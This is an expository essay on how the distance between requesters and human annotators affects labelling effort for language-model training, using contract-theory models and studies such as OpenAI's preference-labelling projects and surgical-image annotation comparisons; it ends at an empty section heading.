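# In-house and external annotators: how distance between requester and worker affects effort and care in labelling

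## Labelling as delegated work: requester, annotator and hidden effort

Data labelling, or annotation, means recording human judgements about data to train or test a machine-learning model. The organisation that wants the labels is the requester, and the person who produces them is the annotator. For large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), the requester is usually an AI company. The annotator may be its employee, a freelance contractor, an employee of a vendor (a company that recruits annotators and sells their labels or hours), or a stranger on a crowd-work platform who labels a few dozen items and leaves.

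In most of these arrangements, the requester sees the label but very little of the work behind it. An annotator who checked an answer for ten minutes can submit the same label as one who glanced at it for ten seconds. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) depends on work that another (the agent) does unseen and for their own reasons.

### What annotators produce

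Language-model developers mostly buy comparisons, demonstrations and grading criteria. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator reads a prompt and two answers, usually both from a model, and marks which is better, often by degree. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in a book on training models with human feedback, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties. It notes that developers still reduce the rating to a binary signal of which answer won before training on it. In a demonstration, the annotator writes a good answer and the developer trains the model to imitate it. Grading criteria, or rubrics, list what an answer to a particular prompt must contain ("gives the maximum daily dose", "warns about alcohol"). A person or another model scores answers against the list, so one careless criterion distorts every score that depends on it.

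Comparisons take a less obvious route into the finished model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use them to train a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

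exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

which depends only on the gap between the scores. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. (Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains on the same pairs, so it inherits the same labels.)

This procedure treats careless and careful labels alike. If careful annotators pick answer A over answer B 90% of the time, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If a fifth of the labels are instead coin flips, which is how Liu and colleagues represent inattention, A's share of wins drops to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. The reward model still ranks A first, but the best-fitting gap shrinks to about 1.5, roughly two thirds of its original size.

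Annotators who choose at random arguably do less harm than those who follow a consistent shortcut, because random choices add noise to the labels but don't bias them. If an annotator saves time by always choosing the longer answer, the reward model will learn to reward length. Lambert lists a preference for verbose answers among the biases to watch for in preference data, along with a tendency to choose an answer based on its opening.

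### Moral hazard, hidden skill and misunderstanding

Careful labelling takes the annotator time and attention, but most of the benefit goes to the requester. The requester also bears most of the harm from carelessness and cannot see whether the annotator was careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Carroll (2021) opens *Contract Theory* with workers in online labour markets who choose how carefully to work, and defines moral hazard as a problem of hidden action, in which the agent would, without incentives, choose something other than what the principal wants, and the principal observes only the result.

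Hidden information is a different problem from hidden effort. It arises when one side knows something relevant that the other does not, such as how good the annotator is at chemistry. Timing helps to distinguish the two problems. Holmström (2016) says in the Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond* that the parties to a pure moral hazard problem know the same things when they sign the contract. The requester knows less than the annotator only afterwards, when the annotator decides how hard to work.

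Suppose three annotators compare two short programs and all choose the faulty one, which has a loop that stops one step too early. Anna saw tidy formatting and moved on, which is moral hazard. Ben read every line but doesn't know the programming language well enough to spot the fault, which is a problem of hidden skill. Chloe found the fault but thought the instructions asked which program a beginner would find easier to read, so she misunderstood the task rather than lacking effort or skill. The three labels are identical, but paying more for accuracy might change Anna's behaviour, while Ben would need training or different items and Chloe would need better instructions.

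Moral hazard does not imply dishonesty. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators have no bad intentions, and name exhaustion and lack of expertise as common sources of poor labels. Exhaustion is closely related to moral hazard, since careful reading takes more effort when an annotator is tired. But Liu and colleagues also expect that, if nobody checks, people will drift towards labelling at random to save effort.

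### The five parts of distance

How serious the problem becomes should depend on how far the requester is from the annotator. Distance in this sense has five parts.

| Part | Close | Distant |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The requester employs the annotator | The annotator has an agreement only with a vendor or platform |
| View of the work | The requester can follow how the annotator reached a label | Only the label arrives |
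| Communication | A question gets an answer the same day | Instructions go out once and nothing comes back |
| Personal ties | The two know each other and talk | The annotator is an account number |
| Expected duration | Both expect to go on working together | The relationship ends with the batch |

These kinds of distance often vary together, but not always, so "in-house" and "external" are not simply two ends of one scale. A salaried annotator working alone in another time zone has a close contractual tie to the requester, who sees almost nothing of the work. A freelance doctor who has reviewed medical answers for the same team for three years has strong personal ties to it despite a loose contract. Even the requester's view of the work can be close in one respect and distant in another. A crowd platform can log every click, scroll and pause, which is more detail than most managers have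 about people sitting in the same room. But the log only shows that a page was open for forty seconds, not whether the annotator weighed the second answer against the first.

By Lambert's account, a typical vendor contract for preference data might run for six weeks, with a delivery every week. The early weeks are spent on calibration, so communication is fairly frequent, but both sides may already expect the relationship to end soon.

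The parts of the distance between requester and worker matter separately because they can favour different ways of paying. *Incentive Pay* (MacKie-Mason, 2008), a set of university lecture slides, reproduces the management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt's summary of when firms should pay for behaviour (a salary for working in the expected way) and when for outcomes. Good information systems and long relationships favour paying for behaviour, while outcomes that are easy to measure favour paying for them. A requester who moves work from employees to a crowd platform may well get better information systems but shorter relationships with workers. The summary gives only the direction of each effect, so we cannot tell from it which is stronger.

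### A model of pay and effort

The simplest formal treatment of moral hazard is a model that Holmström developed with the economist Paul Milgrom. The requester pays

s + b·x,

where s is a fixed sum, x is measured output, and b is the incentive strength: how much pay changes when measured output changes by one unit. For labelling, x could be the annotator's score on a sample of labels that a trusted reviewer has checked. Measured output is effort e plus noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The noise covers everything that moves the score without any change in effort, such as a batch of unusually hard items or a reviewer in a strict mood. The units are such that one unit of effort is worth 1 to the requester.

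Many real schemes pay a bonus above a threshold, but Holmström argues for straight-line pay because people game thresholds. A salesperson who has already hit this month's target will push the next sale into the following month. Likewise, an annotator who has secured the weekly accuracy bonus by Wednesday has little reason to read closely on Thursday. With straight-line pay, the next careful label earns the same whatever came before it.

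Effort costs the annotator c·e²/2, so each further bit of care is more tiring than the last. The annotator also dislikes uncertain pay. With risk aversion r, the burden of carrying the noise in the pay formula is equivalent to losing r·b²·σ²/2. The annotator's net benefit is therefore

s + b·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·σ²/2.

A small increase in effort brings in b and costs c·e. The annotator stops where the two are equal, which gives e = b/c.

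The requester gains e and pays out s + b·e on average. The fixed sum s only moves money from one side to the other, so the best b is the one that makes the joint gain largest, with s then set at whatever level persuades the annotator to accept. After replacing e with b/c, the joint gain is

b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·σ²/2.

Setting its slope with respect to b to zero gives 1/c − b/c − r·b·σ² = 0, and so

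b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²).

With r = 2 and c = 1, we can compare a close pool of annotators, whose work the requester measures fairly well, with a distant pool.

| | Close pool | Distant pool |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance σ² | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Best incentive strength b | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Effort e | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Joint gain | 0.33 | 0.125 |

With perfect measurement, b and e would both be 1 and the joint gain would be 0.5.

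Annotators in the distant pool put in less effort because of the contract that makes sense there. The people in the two pools are identical, with the same dislike of effort and risk. Effort, e = b/c, does not depend on noise, so an annotator in the distant pool would work as hard as one in the close pool if given the same pay formula. The requester doesn't offer that formula because too much of the pay would depend on luck. With the close pool's b = 0.67 and the distant pool's σ² = 1.5, the joint gain is about −0.22, so the project would lose money once the requester added enough fixed pay for annotators to accept the risk.

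This reasoning depends on assumptions that labelling may not satisfy. The example assumes that distance adds noise, but Holmström's lecture does not address distance between requester and annotator. The assumption is plausible where the requester cannot see annotators' reasoning and has to infer care from results. But a platform that hides a few hundred questions with known answers (gold questions) among an annotator's items may measure effort better than a manager who occasionally reads a sample of work from three employees. Under the formula, the crowd should then get stronger incentives and would put in more effort than the employees.

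Effort is also a single quantity in the model, whereas an annotator divides attention among several things, and pay for the measurable ones can draw effort away from the rest. Pay is also the only motive in the model, so a flat hourly wage (b = 0) would produce no effort, which is plainly false of most salaried work. Holmström points out that most employees are on fixed pay, and allows for people who enjoy some amount of effort for its own sake. Personal ties and the hope of further work, which the formula omits, could raise effort in the same way. If they do, a close pool might work harder than a distant one even when the requester measures both equally well.

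Risk aversion is a more plausible assumption when a week's pay, or access to the platform, depends on an audit of twenty items than when workers label hundreds of small items and luck should average out. A similar result holds without risk aversion. Carroll analyses workers who are indifferent to risk but whom the principal cannot fine, so their pay never falls below zero. The principal then has to motivate them with rewards alone, and the worker keeps some of the gain. In the standard version, the principal settles for no more effort than would be best for the two of them jointly, and often for less.

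If neither obstacle existed, the solution would be for the worker to buy the whole enterprise up front and keep everything it earned. In labelling, annotators would take a stake in the finished model. Liu and colleagues explain that even a partial stake would fail because developers pool labels from many people and often mix in machine-generated data, so the model's performance shows almost nothing about one annotator's care.

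### Buying better measurement

So far σ² has been fixed, but a requester can pay to reduce it by having a reviewer check more labels, recording screens, or talking to annotators about how they reached their answers. Monitoring means paying to learn about effort in ways like these.

Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an additional signal has value if and only if it adds information about what the agent did beyond what the existing measure reveals. Even a noisy signal can meet this test. Time spent on a page is a poor guide to care, but a five-second decision on two 900-word answers is still evidence about the annotator's effort that the accuracy score may not capture.

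The requester can also use a signal about other annotators. If a large group of them labels the same batch, the requester can work out how difficult the batch is from their average score. If batch difficulty causes half the noise in the distant pool, subtracting that average from the annotator's own score cuts σ² from 1.5 to 0.75 and raises the best b from 0.25 to 0.4.

MacKie-Mason summarises the monitoring intensity principle of the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts as spending more on monitoring when incentives are stronger. When little money depends on a measurement, errors in it do little damage. Noise reduces the joint gain by r·b²·σ²/2, so cutting the variance by one unit is worth r·b²/2. With r = 2, that is 0.44 at the close pool's incentive strength and 0.06 at the distant pool's, a sevenfold difference.

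Conversely, better measurement makes stronger incentives worthwhile. Suppose the requester invests in checking and reduces the distant pool's variance from 1.5 to 0.25. If the pay formula stays at b = 0.25, effort does not change, and the joint gain rises by only 0.08, all of it from relieving annotators of risk. If the requester also raises b to 0.67, the joint gain rises by 0.21. In this model, a company that adds elaborate quality checks but keeps paying a flat rate does not change effort, though it may still have good reason to check, for instance to throw out bad labels. The calculation also suggests why some requesters might settle into weak incentives with light checking and others into strong incentives with heavy checking, since they would gain little by changing only one.

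*Optimal monitoring design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) models a principal who buys independent signals about effort, each at the same cost, much as a requester might pay a reviewer per label checked. The cheapest way to secure a given level of effort is to keep buying signals until the evidence crosses an upper or a lower threshold, and then to pay one of two wages. Because this contract uses a single bonus rather than linear pay, the linear formula is a convenient way to see the trade-off between risk and effort but does not prove that piece rates beat bonuses.

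### The chain of requester, vendor and annotator

Many requesters contract with a vendor rather than directly with annotators. The vendor hires, instructs and pays the annotators. It is therefore the requester's agent and the annotators' principal, so hidden action is possible in both relationships.

The linear model extends to this case without much trouble. Suppose the requester's payment to the vendor rises by B for each unit of measured output, and the vendor, which does not mind risk, chooses the annotators' incentive strength b. Each unit of effort is now worth B to the vendor instead of 1, and the same steps as before give

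b = B/(1 + r·c·σ²).

In the close pool, if the vendor's fee is only half as sensitive to quality as the requester's own interest (B = 0.5), the vendor sets b at 0.33, and effort halves. A vendor paid a fixed price per label, with no consequences for quality (B = 0), has no financial reason to reward care, even if it could measure care well. The annotators' incentives will follow the vendor's, even if the requester writes "high accuracy" into the instructions.

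Intermediaries also reduce what the requester keeps when effort plays no part. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies a requester, a platform and a pool of workers, where each worker's cost and the platform's rules for choosing and paying workers are hidden. In its running example, a task has an even chance of success and is worth 4 if it succeeds, and each of two workers has a private cost between 0 and 1. The task is always worth doing, and a requester who dealt directly with the workers would always get it done and keep 1.33 on average. If the requester uses the platform, its best offer is a 0.42 share of the reward, and the platform then maximises its profit by turning away any worker whose cost is above 0.42. One time in three, this excludes both workers and the task is not done. The requester keeps 0.77 on average, about two fifths less than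 by dealing directly. Economists call this double marginalisation, because two parties in succession each take a margin. Under a standard condition on how costs are distributed, the loss approaches zero as the number of workers grows, which suggests that it matters more for scarce specialists than for general labelling.

But a vendor may know its annotators far better than the requester could. Walton and Carroll (2019), in *When are Robust Contracts Linear?*, ask whether that knowledge makes up for the additional margin. They find that a principal who is unsure what the worker can do can guarantee the highest payoff by contracting directly, a lower one through a fully informed supervisor, and the lowest through a partly informed one. This is a worst-case result. Both comparisons also assume that the requester can reach the same workers at no additional cost, but access to workers is much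 of what a vendor sells.

Dealings between customers and data vendors give some support to the worry. Lambert describes data companies repeatedly failing to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Customers also expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, and even a small order can cost around $500,000. When a batch turns out badly, the customer cannot tell from the labels alone whether the annotators cut corners of their own accord or because the way the vendor paid them made it sensible.

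## Choosing between employees, contractors, vendors and crowds

A requester can remove one layer of this uncertainty by hiring annotators directly, but it then has to recruit, train and supervise them. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) describes how the financial data company Bloomberg weighs the options. The guide grew out of a 2019 workshop with more than 30 annotation managers, who also rated the importance of each practice. Its advice is therefore based on experienced opinion rather than an experiment.

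### Cost, speed and confidentiality

The guide covers crowds, vendors and full-time employees. It leaves out freelancers whom the requester manages directly, so the contractor column below is based mostly on OpenAI's account of a project in 2020.

| | Employees | Direct contractors | Vendors | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Salaries, sometimes from another budget | Hourly wages, plus recruiting and training | Relatively low | Lowest |
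| Speed | Quick if staff are free | Training comes first | Slow to start: contract, hiring, access to tools | Fastest |
| Confidentiality | Can handle personal and legally restricted data | Depends on the contract (OpenAI's project used public Reddit posts) | Some non-public data, under a confidentiality agreement | Best kept to public data |
| Supervision | Close, with an annotation lead | Researchers track agreement with each person | Can be close, but harder across time zones | Little supervision of individuals |
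| Communication | Long guidelines, training and feedback | Chat room and video calls | Long guidelines, training and feedback | Short written instructions |

Confidentiality can rule out a pool of workers before anyone compares prices. Under the guide's rule, a bank must use its own employees to label customer complaints that contain names and account numbers. If the project is too large for them, the guide suggests extending the timeline or building a first version with fewer labels.

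Tseng and colleagues recommend employees for projects with no labelling budget of their own, but this saves the project money only because another budget pays the employees' salaries. Employees and vendors also typically need more supervision than a crowd, which takes up somebody's time. If nobody on the team is free to review work or answer questions, the team might gain little from paying for annotators who are closer to it.

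Crowds are fast because a requester can post a job as soon as it has designed the task and loaded the data, but the instructions have to be short. Crowd workers earn by the item, so time spent reading a long manual is unpaid, and the guide warns that complicated reference material makes them harder to recruit. It recommends splitting complicated work into small tasks that need little explanation. With medical answers, for instance, a crowd could mark every sentence that recommends a drug, and a pharmacist could check the doses. Splitting works less well for pairwise comparisons of long answers, where the better answer may be the one whose parts fit together.

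### Why employment comes as a package

Holmström and Milgrom (1994), in *The Firm as an Incentive System*, give a reason to expect that requesters will rarely be able to combine the best features of several pools, such as an employee's supervision with a crowd worker's pay per item. They treat strong performance pay, workers' ownership of their tools and workers' freedom from direct control as complements, which means that more of one makes more of the others worthwhile. Employment is the opposite on all three, with weak performance pay, tools that belong to the employer and control over the worker's time.

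Side work shows why control and pay are linked. Suppose an annotator with an eight-hour day can also take jobs from another platform. As in the linear model, an hour of attention to the requester's task is worth 1 to the requester and earns the annotator b in extra pay. An hour of side work is worth 0.6 to the annotator at first, and this falls by 0.1 with each hour as the best jobs run out. The annotator does side work until another hour of it would be worth less than b.

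| Incentive strength b | Hours of side work | Joint gain from banning it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 0 (flat wage) | 6 | 4.2 |

The joint gain is what the requester recovers minus what the annotator gives up. With strong incentives, the ban achieves nothing, because the annotator had no wish to do side work. With a flat wage, it recovers most of the day. Conversely, raising b from 0 to 0.67 gains 4.2 if the annotator is free to take side work and nothing if the requester already bans it. (The example assumes that someone with no side work will label attentively, which a ban can't ensure.)

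Workers on strong performance pay have little reason to look after tools that belong to someone else. In labelling, those tools are mostly the written guidelines and the annotation software. Annotators paid per item lose money when they stop to report a bug or point out that two rules conflict, while salaried annotators do not. A requester that wants annotators to help improve its guidelines therefore has a reason to tie their pay only loosely to output.

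Holmström's lecture slides, on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, compare employment with contracting. Employment combines many constraints and weak incentives with close monitoring of inputs, such as hours and conduct, while contracting combines few constraints and strong incentives with close monitoring of output. The constraints on employees include having to work in the office and not being allowed to work for other companies. The slides also describe employees' wish to be appreciated as a "key driver", but the linear formula has no term for it.

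If the argument holds for labelling, in-house teams will work fixed hours for flat pay on the requester's own software, while crowd workers will be paid per accepted item and choose when, where and on what machine they work. Requesters should also bring labelling in-house when its quality is hardest to score, because strong incentives are dangerous when the score misses much of what matters. A flat hourly wage for unsupervised people at home would be the arrangement most likely to fail.

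Holmström and Milgrom relate their theory mainly to evidence on sales forces. Applying it to labelling is an extrapolation, and OpenAI's experience suggests one amendment, that a requester can adopt many of the features of employment without employing anyone.

### OpenAI's change of practice

In 2019, OpenAI's arrangement was close to pure contracting. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, on people's choices among four options, such as four summaries of the same Reddit post. They bought the choices from the vendor Scale AI through a software interface that took a text with four options and returned the choice as a number from 0 to 3. Scale learned what the researchers wanted from a few lines of instructions and about 100 example comparisons.

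Scale taught the task to a few trusted labellers and kept the items on which several of them agreed. It then monitored a larger group of freelancers by mixing those items into their work, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. The freelancers' incentive was therefore to match the trusted labellers, who had learned the task from a written description.

Quality control was harder because the researchers collected labels while the model was training and needed quick answers. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model.

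The model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Copied sentences are usually true, and a labeller can check for copying very quickly. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers did little more than this check, and admitted that they had failed to detect and penalise it.

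Low effort may explain why labellers favoured copied summaries, but a conscientious labeller could also have favoured them, because labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying.

The agreement rates were low, and the paper reports them inconsistently. The main text gives 46% as the rate at which the authors agreed with Scale's labellers on four-way summary choices. An appendix table gives 38% ± 5% for that comparison and 46% ± 2% for agreement between labellers. The main text's figure for a second task, choosing the most positive continuation of a story, also matches the table's figure for agreement between labellers. Most likely, the main text's figures came from the wrong row and the authors agreed with labellers on about 38% of summaries. Two authors agreed with each other 61% of the time.

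In OpenAI's next summarisation project, in 2020, the researchers first made many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few labellers and talked through their disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. The labellers came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and from two labelling vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. The changes affected some of the five parts of distance much more than others.

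| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Freelancers working through Scale | About 80 contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge |
| View of the work | A number for each item | OpenAI's own labelling website, written notes and individual agreement rates |
| Communication | Short instructions and about 100 examples | Paid training with feedback, a shared chat room, office hours and video calls |
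| Personal ties | Researchers dealt with the vendor | Some labellers talked one-to-one with researchers |
| Expected duration | Scale dropped freelancers who failed its tests | OpenAI kept good labellers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest |

OpenAI paid labellers by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they evaluated. It said that hiring contractors instead of using crowdsourcing websites allowed a "hands-on relationship", and that labellers in the earlier project had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought average. This arrangement had most of the features of employment, including weak pay incentives, close supervision and use of the requester's own tools. But the contractors could lose the work, so they had some financial reason to take care.

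OpenAI had labellers write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. The notes were meant to expose ambiguous summaries, but they also served as a check on effort. It is hard to write down what a summary says without reading it, whereas a labeller can choose between summaries at random.

Labellers in the 2020 project agreed with researchers on 77% ± 2% of two-way choices, while researchers agreed with each other on 73% ± 4%. We can't directly compare 77% with the earlier 38% or 46%, because two people choosing at random agree 50% of the time with two options and 25% of the time with four. A rough correction subtracts the chance rate from the agreement rate and divides the result by 100% minus the chance rate, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

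| | Between researchers | Researcher and labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, four options | 0.48 | 0.17 (0.28 using the main text's 46%) |
| 2020, two options | 0.46 | 0.54 |

After correction for chance, researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, while labellers' agreement rose from far below that level to roughly match it. The different chance rates therefore don't account for the improvement. The labellers' apparent lead in 2020, 77% to 73%, may be noise, because the margins of error overlap. The correction is crude because it assumes that people who disagree spread their choices evenly, whereas in a four-way choice they may be torn between two good options. The 77% also comes from comparisons between summaries by a single model. Across the whole training set, agreement was 73% ± 3%, or 0.46 after correction.

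The cause of the improvement is much harder to identify. OpenAI changed the task, instructions, pay, training, feedback and deadlines at the same time, and it no longer needed labels within moments of requesting them. It also kept only the labellers who were fast enough and agreed with researchers often enough during training, so the agreement rate would have risen even if nobody had worked more carefully. Some labellers still came through Scale, so the contractual relationship became closer by far less than communication did. If reduced distance explains part of the gain, the change in contracts is unlikely to be the reason.

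Closer contact with labellers did not remove every bias. OpenAI's labellers in 2020 tended to prefer longer summaries, and its models learned to write up to the maximum length. People preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% of the time when the researchers controlled for length.

Close management has a fixed cost, so it favours long working relationships. Ziegler and colleagues point out that even under the 2019 arrangement, finding good workers meant paying for answers to test questions and discarding the work of people who failed. In a short project, this could cost more than the labels. If vetting a labeller takes 50 test items, it makes up half of the paid work when the labeller goes on to label 50 real items, but only about 1% when they label 5,000.

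### Screening for InstructGPT

OpenAI kept the hands-on approach for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that learned to follow written instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They also hired a separate group from the same sources and did not train the model on its labels, to see whether other people would like the model as much as its trainers did.

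Only the training group had to pass a screening test, and its members agreed with one another 72.6% ± 1.5% of the time, compared with 77.3% ± 1.3% for the unscreened group. Ouyang and colleagues used the test to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful answers, not to measure effort. People chosen for those skills may have more to disagree about, so the lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean the screening backfired.

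Agreement is also a poor measure of care when annotators can share a shortcut. Two people who always choose the longer answer will agree every time. The figures don't show that the unscreened group did this, and they could equally have been judging easier comparisons. Without trusted answers to check both groups against, we cannot tell which did better work.

The choice of group seems to have mattered little for the finished model. Unscreened labellers preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did. The researchers also split the training labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This suggests that the reward models mostly learned preferences common to all the labellers, which could include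 shared habits, good or bad.

### Annotation companies compared with Mechanical Turk

Work on medical images allows a more direct comparison, because different pools labelled the same items. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) asked 156 annotators from four annotation companies and 708 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work platform, to outline surgical instruments in video from keyhole operations. Each company and the crowd outlined the same 234 frames four times under each of three sets of instructions, producing 14,040 annotated images.

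The two pools resembled the packages that Holmström and Milgrom describe. Company annotators were mostly full-time employees who worked in an office on the company's computers, while crowd workers were freelancers who worked remotely on their own.

The researchers scored each outline by its overlap with a high-quality reference, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They counted a score of 0 as a severe error, which an annotator would make by missing an instrument entirely. With the shortest instructions, the four companies made a median of 307 severe errors, compared with 549 for the crowd. The median overlap score was 0.93 for the companies and 0.67 for the crowd. In a statistical model that accounted for the image, the instructions and variation between workers, a professional's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times a crowd worker's. If a crowd worker had a 50% chance of a severe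 error on an image, a professional would have about an 8% chance.

Better instructions helped both the companies and the crowd, but only when they included pictures. Expanding the text from 168 words to 446 made no significant difference. A third version, which added example images and ran to 961 words on 16 slides, reduced severe errors by a median of 34.4% at the companies and by 13.6% in the crowd, compared with the 446-word text. The improvement came mainly on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments.

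The crowd may have gained less because its workers had less reason to read the instructions. Each crowd worker labelled four images, while each professional labelled 72. At 240 words a minute, the longest instructions take about four minutes to read, which is a minute per image for the crowd worker and three seconds per image for the professional. Skipping them therefore saves the crowd worker much more time relative to the size of the job. A short relationship could reduce care in this way even among equally conscientious workers, though Rädsch and colleagues did not test this.

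The same difference in workload complicates the main result, because the professionals had 18 times as much practice. The two groups also used different annotation software, although all the annotators were new to theirs. Help from the requester cannot explain why the companies' annotators did better, because the researchers answered no questions about the instructions and communicated very little with the companies.

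The crowd workers were also screened for experience and quality. They needed at least 5,000 accepted tasks and a 98% acceptance rate, which is stricter than researchers usually require. The researchers also chose companies with a strong record on large projects. One company, understand.ai, provided the annotations, paid for part of the work and had employed Rädsch.

### Prices and vendors' internal checks

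A vendor usually checks its annotators' work before delivering it and includes the cost in its price. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assured*, obtained company labels for the same kind of surgical images from before and after this internal check. The larger study covered 57,648 annotated images, 924 annotators and 34 quality-assurance workers, who reviewed each annotation and corrected it where they thought necessary.

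Having reviewers check the labels did little to improve them. When the reviewers had only the shortest instructions, quality did not improve substantially. With the better instructions, the median overlap score did not change at two of the four companies and rose by less than 2% at the other two. Most of the severe errors remained after review, and more expensive companies did not have better checks. Giving annotators instructions with pictures improved the labels far more than adding a reviewer did.

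The study compared labels before and after review, which measures how much reviewers fix. It doesn't show whether, or how much, expecting a review changes annotators' effort, because the annotators knew from the start that someone would check their work. Any effect of knowing this was already in the "before" labels. It could have made them more careful, or less careful if they left difficult outlines for someone else to correct.

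Reviewers' effort is also hidden from the requester. Checking an outline properly takes longer than simply approving it, but if the outline was good, the result looks the same. Companies differed greatly in how many images their reviewers changed, which could reflect different levels of care or different standards. Reviews were more likely to help on images with dark or overlapping instruments, so the 2024 paper suggests concentrating them on those images.

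The results contradict Bloomberg's advice that crowds cost least. The companies charged between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the crowd cost for the same images, with a median saving of 61.1%, even though their price included the internal check. About 20% of the crowd's images were also spam, which Rädsch and colleagues define as deliberately poor work submitted to collect the payment, while the companies delivered none. Excluding spam raises the crowd's price per usable image by a quarter, so the median company charged less than a third as much, even before accounting for the crowd's higher rate of severe errors.

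Each view of cost could be right for a different kind of work. Outlining an instrument is slow, and workers can finish fastest by doing it badly, whereas the guide refers to simple tasks that need minimal skill. The companies' annotators also worked in low-cost countries, and the researchers followed published advice on paying crowd workers fairly. A requester that paid a crowd less, or bought labels from a company in an expensive city, might get the opposite ranking. The researchers could not disclose the companies' names or actual prices, so the study cannot settle this.

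### Separating selection from effort

One pool may produce better labels than another because it contains better annotators (selection) or because its terms lead the same people to work more carefully (effort). If the gap comes from selection, the requester can keep a distant pool and screen applicants more strictly. If it comes from effort, stricter screening will help little, and the requester needs to change the pay, the supervision or the relationship with annotators.

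Suppose skilled annotators label 90% of items correctly when they are careful and 80% when they rush. For less skilled annotators, the figures are 75% and 65%. In a company, 80% of annotators are skilled, and the terms of work make everyone careful. In a crowd, 40% are skilled, and the terms make everyone rush.

| | The crowd's annotators | The company's annotators |
|---|---|---|
| On the crowd's terms | 71% | 77% |
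| On the company's terms | 81% | 87% |

A requester that compares the two pools sees only the 71% and the 87%. Selection accounts for 6 points of the 16-point gap and effort for 10, but the requester cannot know that without one of the other two entries in the table. The same two figures could arise if everyone were equally careful and the company had hired far better people.

OpenAI's 2020 results combine the effects of selecting workers and managing them. The training threshold and the dismissals changed who did the labelling, while the feedback and conversation could change how the same people worked. When the researchers later left out labels from workers with poorer agreement rates, their reward model did not improve, which is some evidence that selection doesn't fully explain the results. But removing labels also leaves less data to train on, so this doesn't show that turning those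 workers away at the start would have been pointless.

InstructGPT comes closer to isolating the effect of selection, since the screened and unscreened labellers came from the same sources. But it screened for qualities other than effort and reported only how often labellers agreed, so it provides little evidence about whether requesters can identify careful people in advance.

In the surgical-image studies, companies and crowds differed in both respects, as well as in practice and software. The spam does show a weakness in selecting workers by acceptance rate, since a fifth of the crowd's images were spam even though every worker had a nearly perfect rate. The rate reflects how often earlier requesters rejected someone's work, and requesters who rarely check work will rarely reject it. Some of the spammers might have worked properly in an office with a supervisor nearby, and others might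 never have been hired, but we can't tell from the data how many there were of each.

None of these studies assigned distance at random. A trial could do so by recruiting annotators from one source, testing their skill and randomly splitting them into two groups. One group would get a named reviewer, a chat room and the prospect of months of work, while the other would get written instructions and one batch at a time. Both would have the same items, software and hourly wage. A difference in accuracy could not then come from who was in each group, but the trial would not separate care from understanding, because the chat room would also help annotators correct misread instructions. To measure how the arrangement affects who applies, the requester could advertise the close and distant versions separately and give everyone the close one after they had accepted, so that any remaining difference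 in accuracy would come from who had applied.

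## Checking labels: what to compare them with and how many to inspect

A requester needs to know how carefully each annotator, in-house or external, is labelling. It can compare each preference label with, for example, an expert's choice or the annotator's own earlier choice, and work out how often a careful annotator would match that choice. It can't simply mark the labels right or wrong, because two careful people may prefer different answers.

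### Estimating care from a pass rate

Liu and colleagues describe an annotator's care with one number, η, the share of items the annotator judges carefully. The annotator decides the rest by flipping a coin.

A check is any comparison that a label can pass or fail. With two options, a coin flip passes half the time. A careful label passes with probability (1 + c)/2, where c measures how informative the check is. At c = 0, careful labels pass no more often than coin flips, and at c = 1 they always pass. The annotator's overall pass rate is therefore

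η·(1 + c)/2 + (1 − η)·1/2 = (1 + c·η)/2.

A requester that knows c can calculate η from the pass rate. If c is 0.5 and an annotator passes 72.5% of checks, then c·η is 0.45 and η is 0.9. Liu and colleagues prove that nothing else in the pass-fail record adds information about η, so the requester only needs to count the passes. But a wrong value of c gives a wrong estimate of care. If c were really 0.6, the same pass rate would mean that η was 0.75. The simplest way to find c is probably to give the same check to a few people whose care the requester already trusts.

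The model makes two simplifications that cause problems later. It assumes that an annotator has the same η on every item, easy or hard, and that all carelessness is random guessing, which leaves out shortcuts such as always choosing the longer answer.

### Asking an expert to relabel a sample

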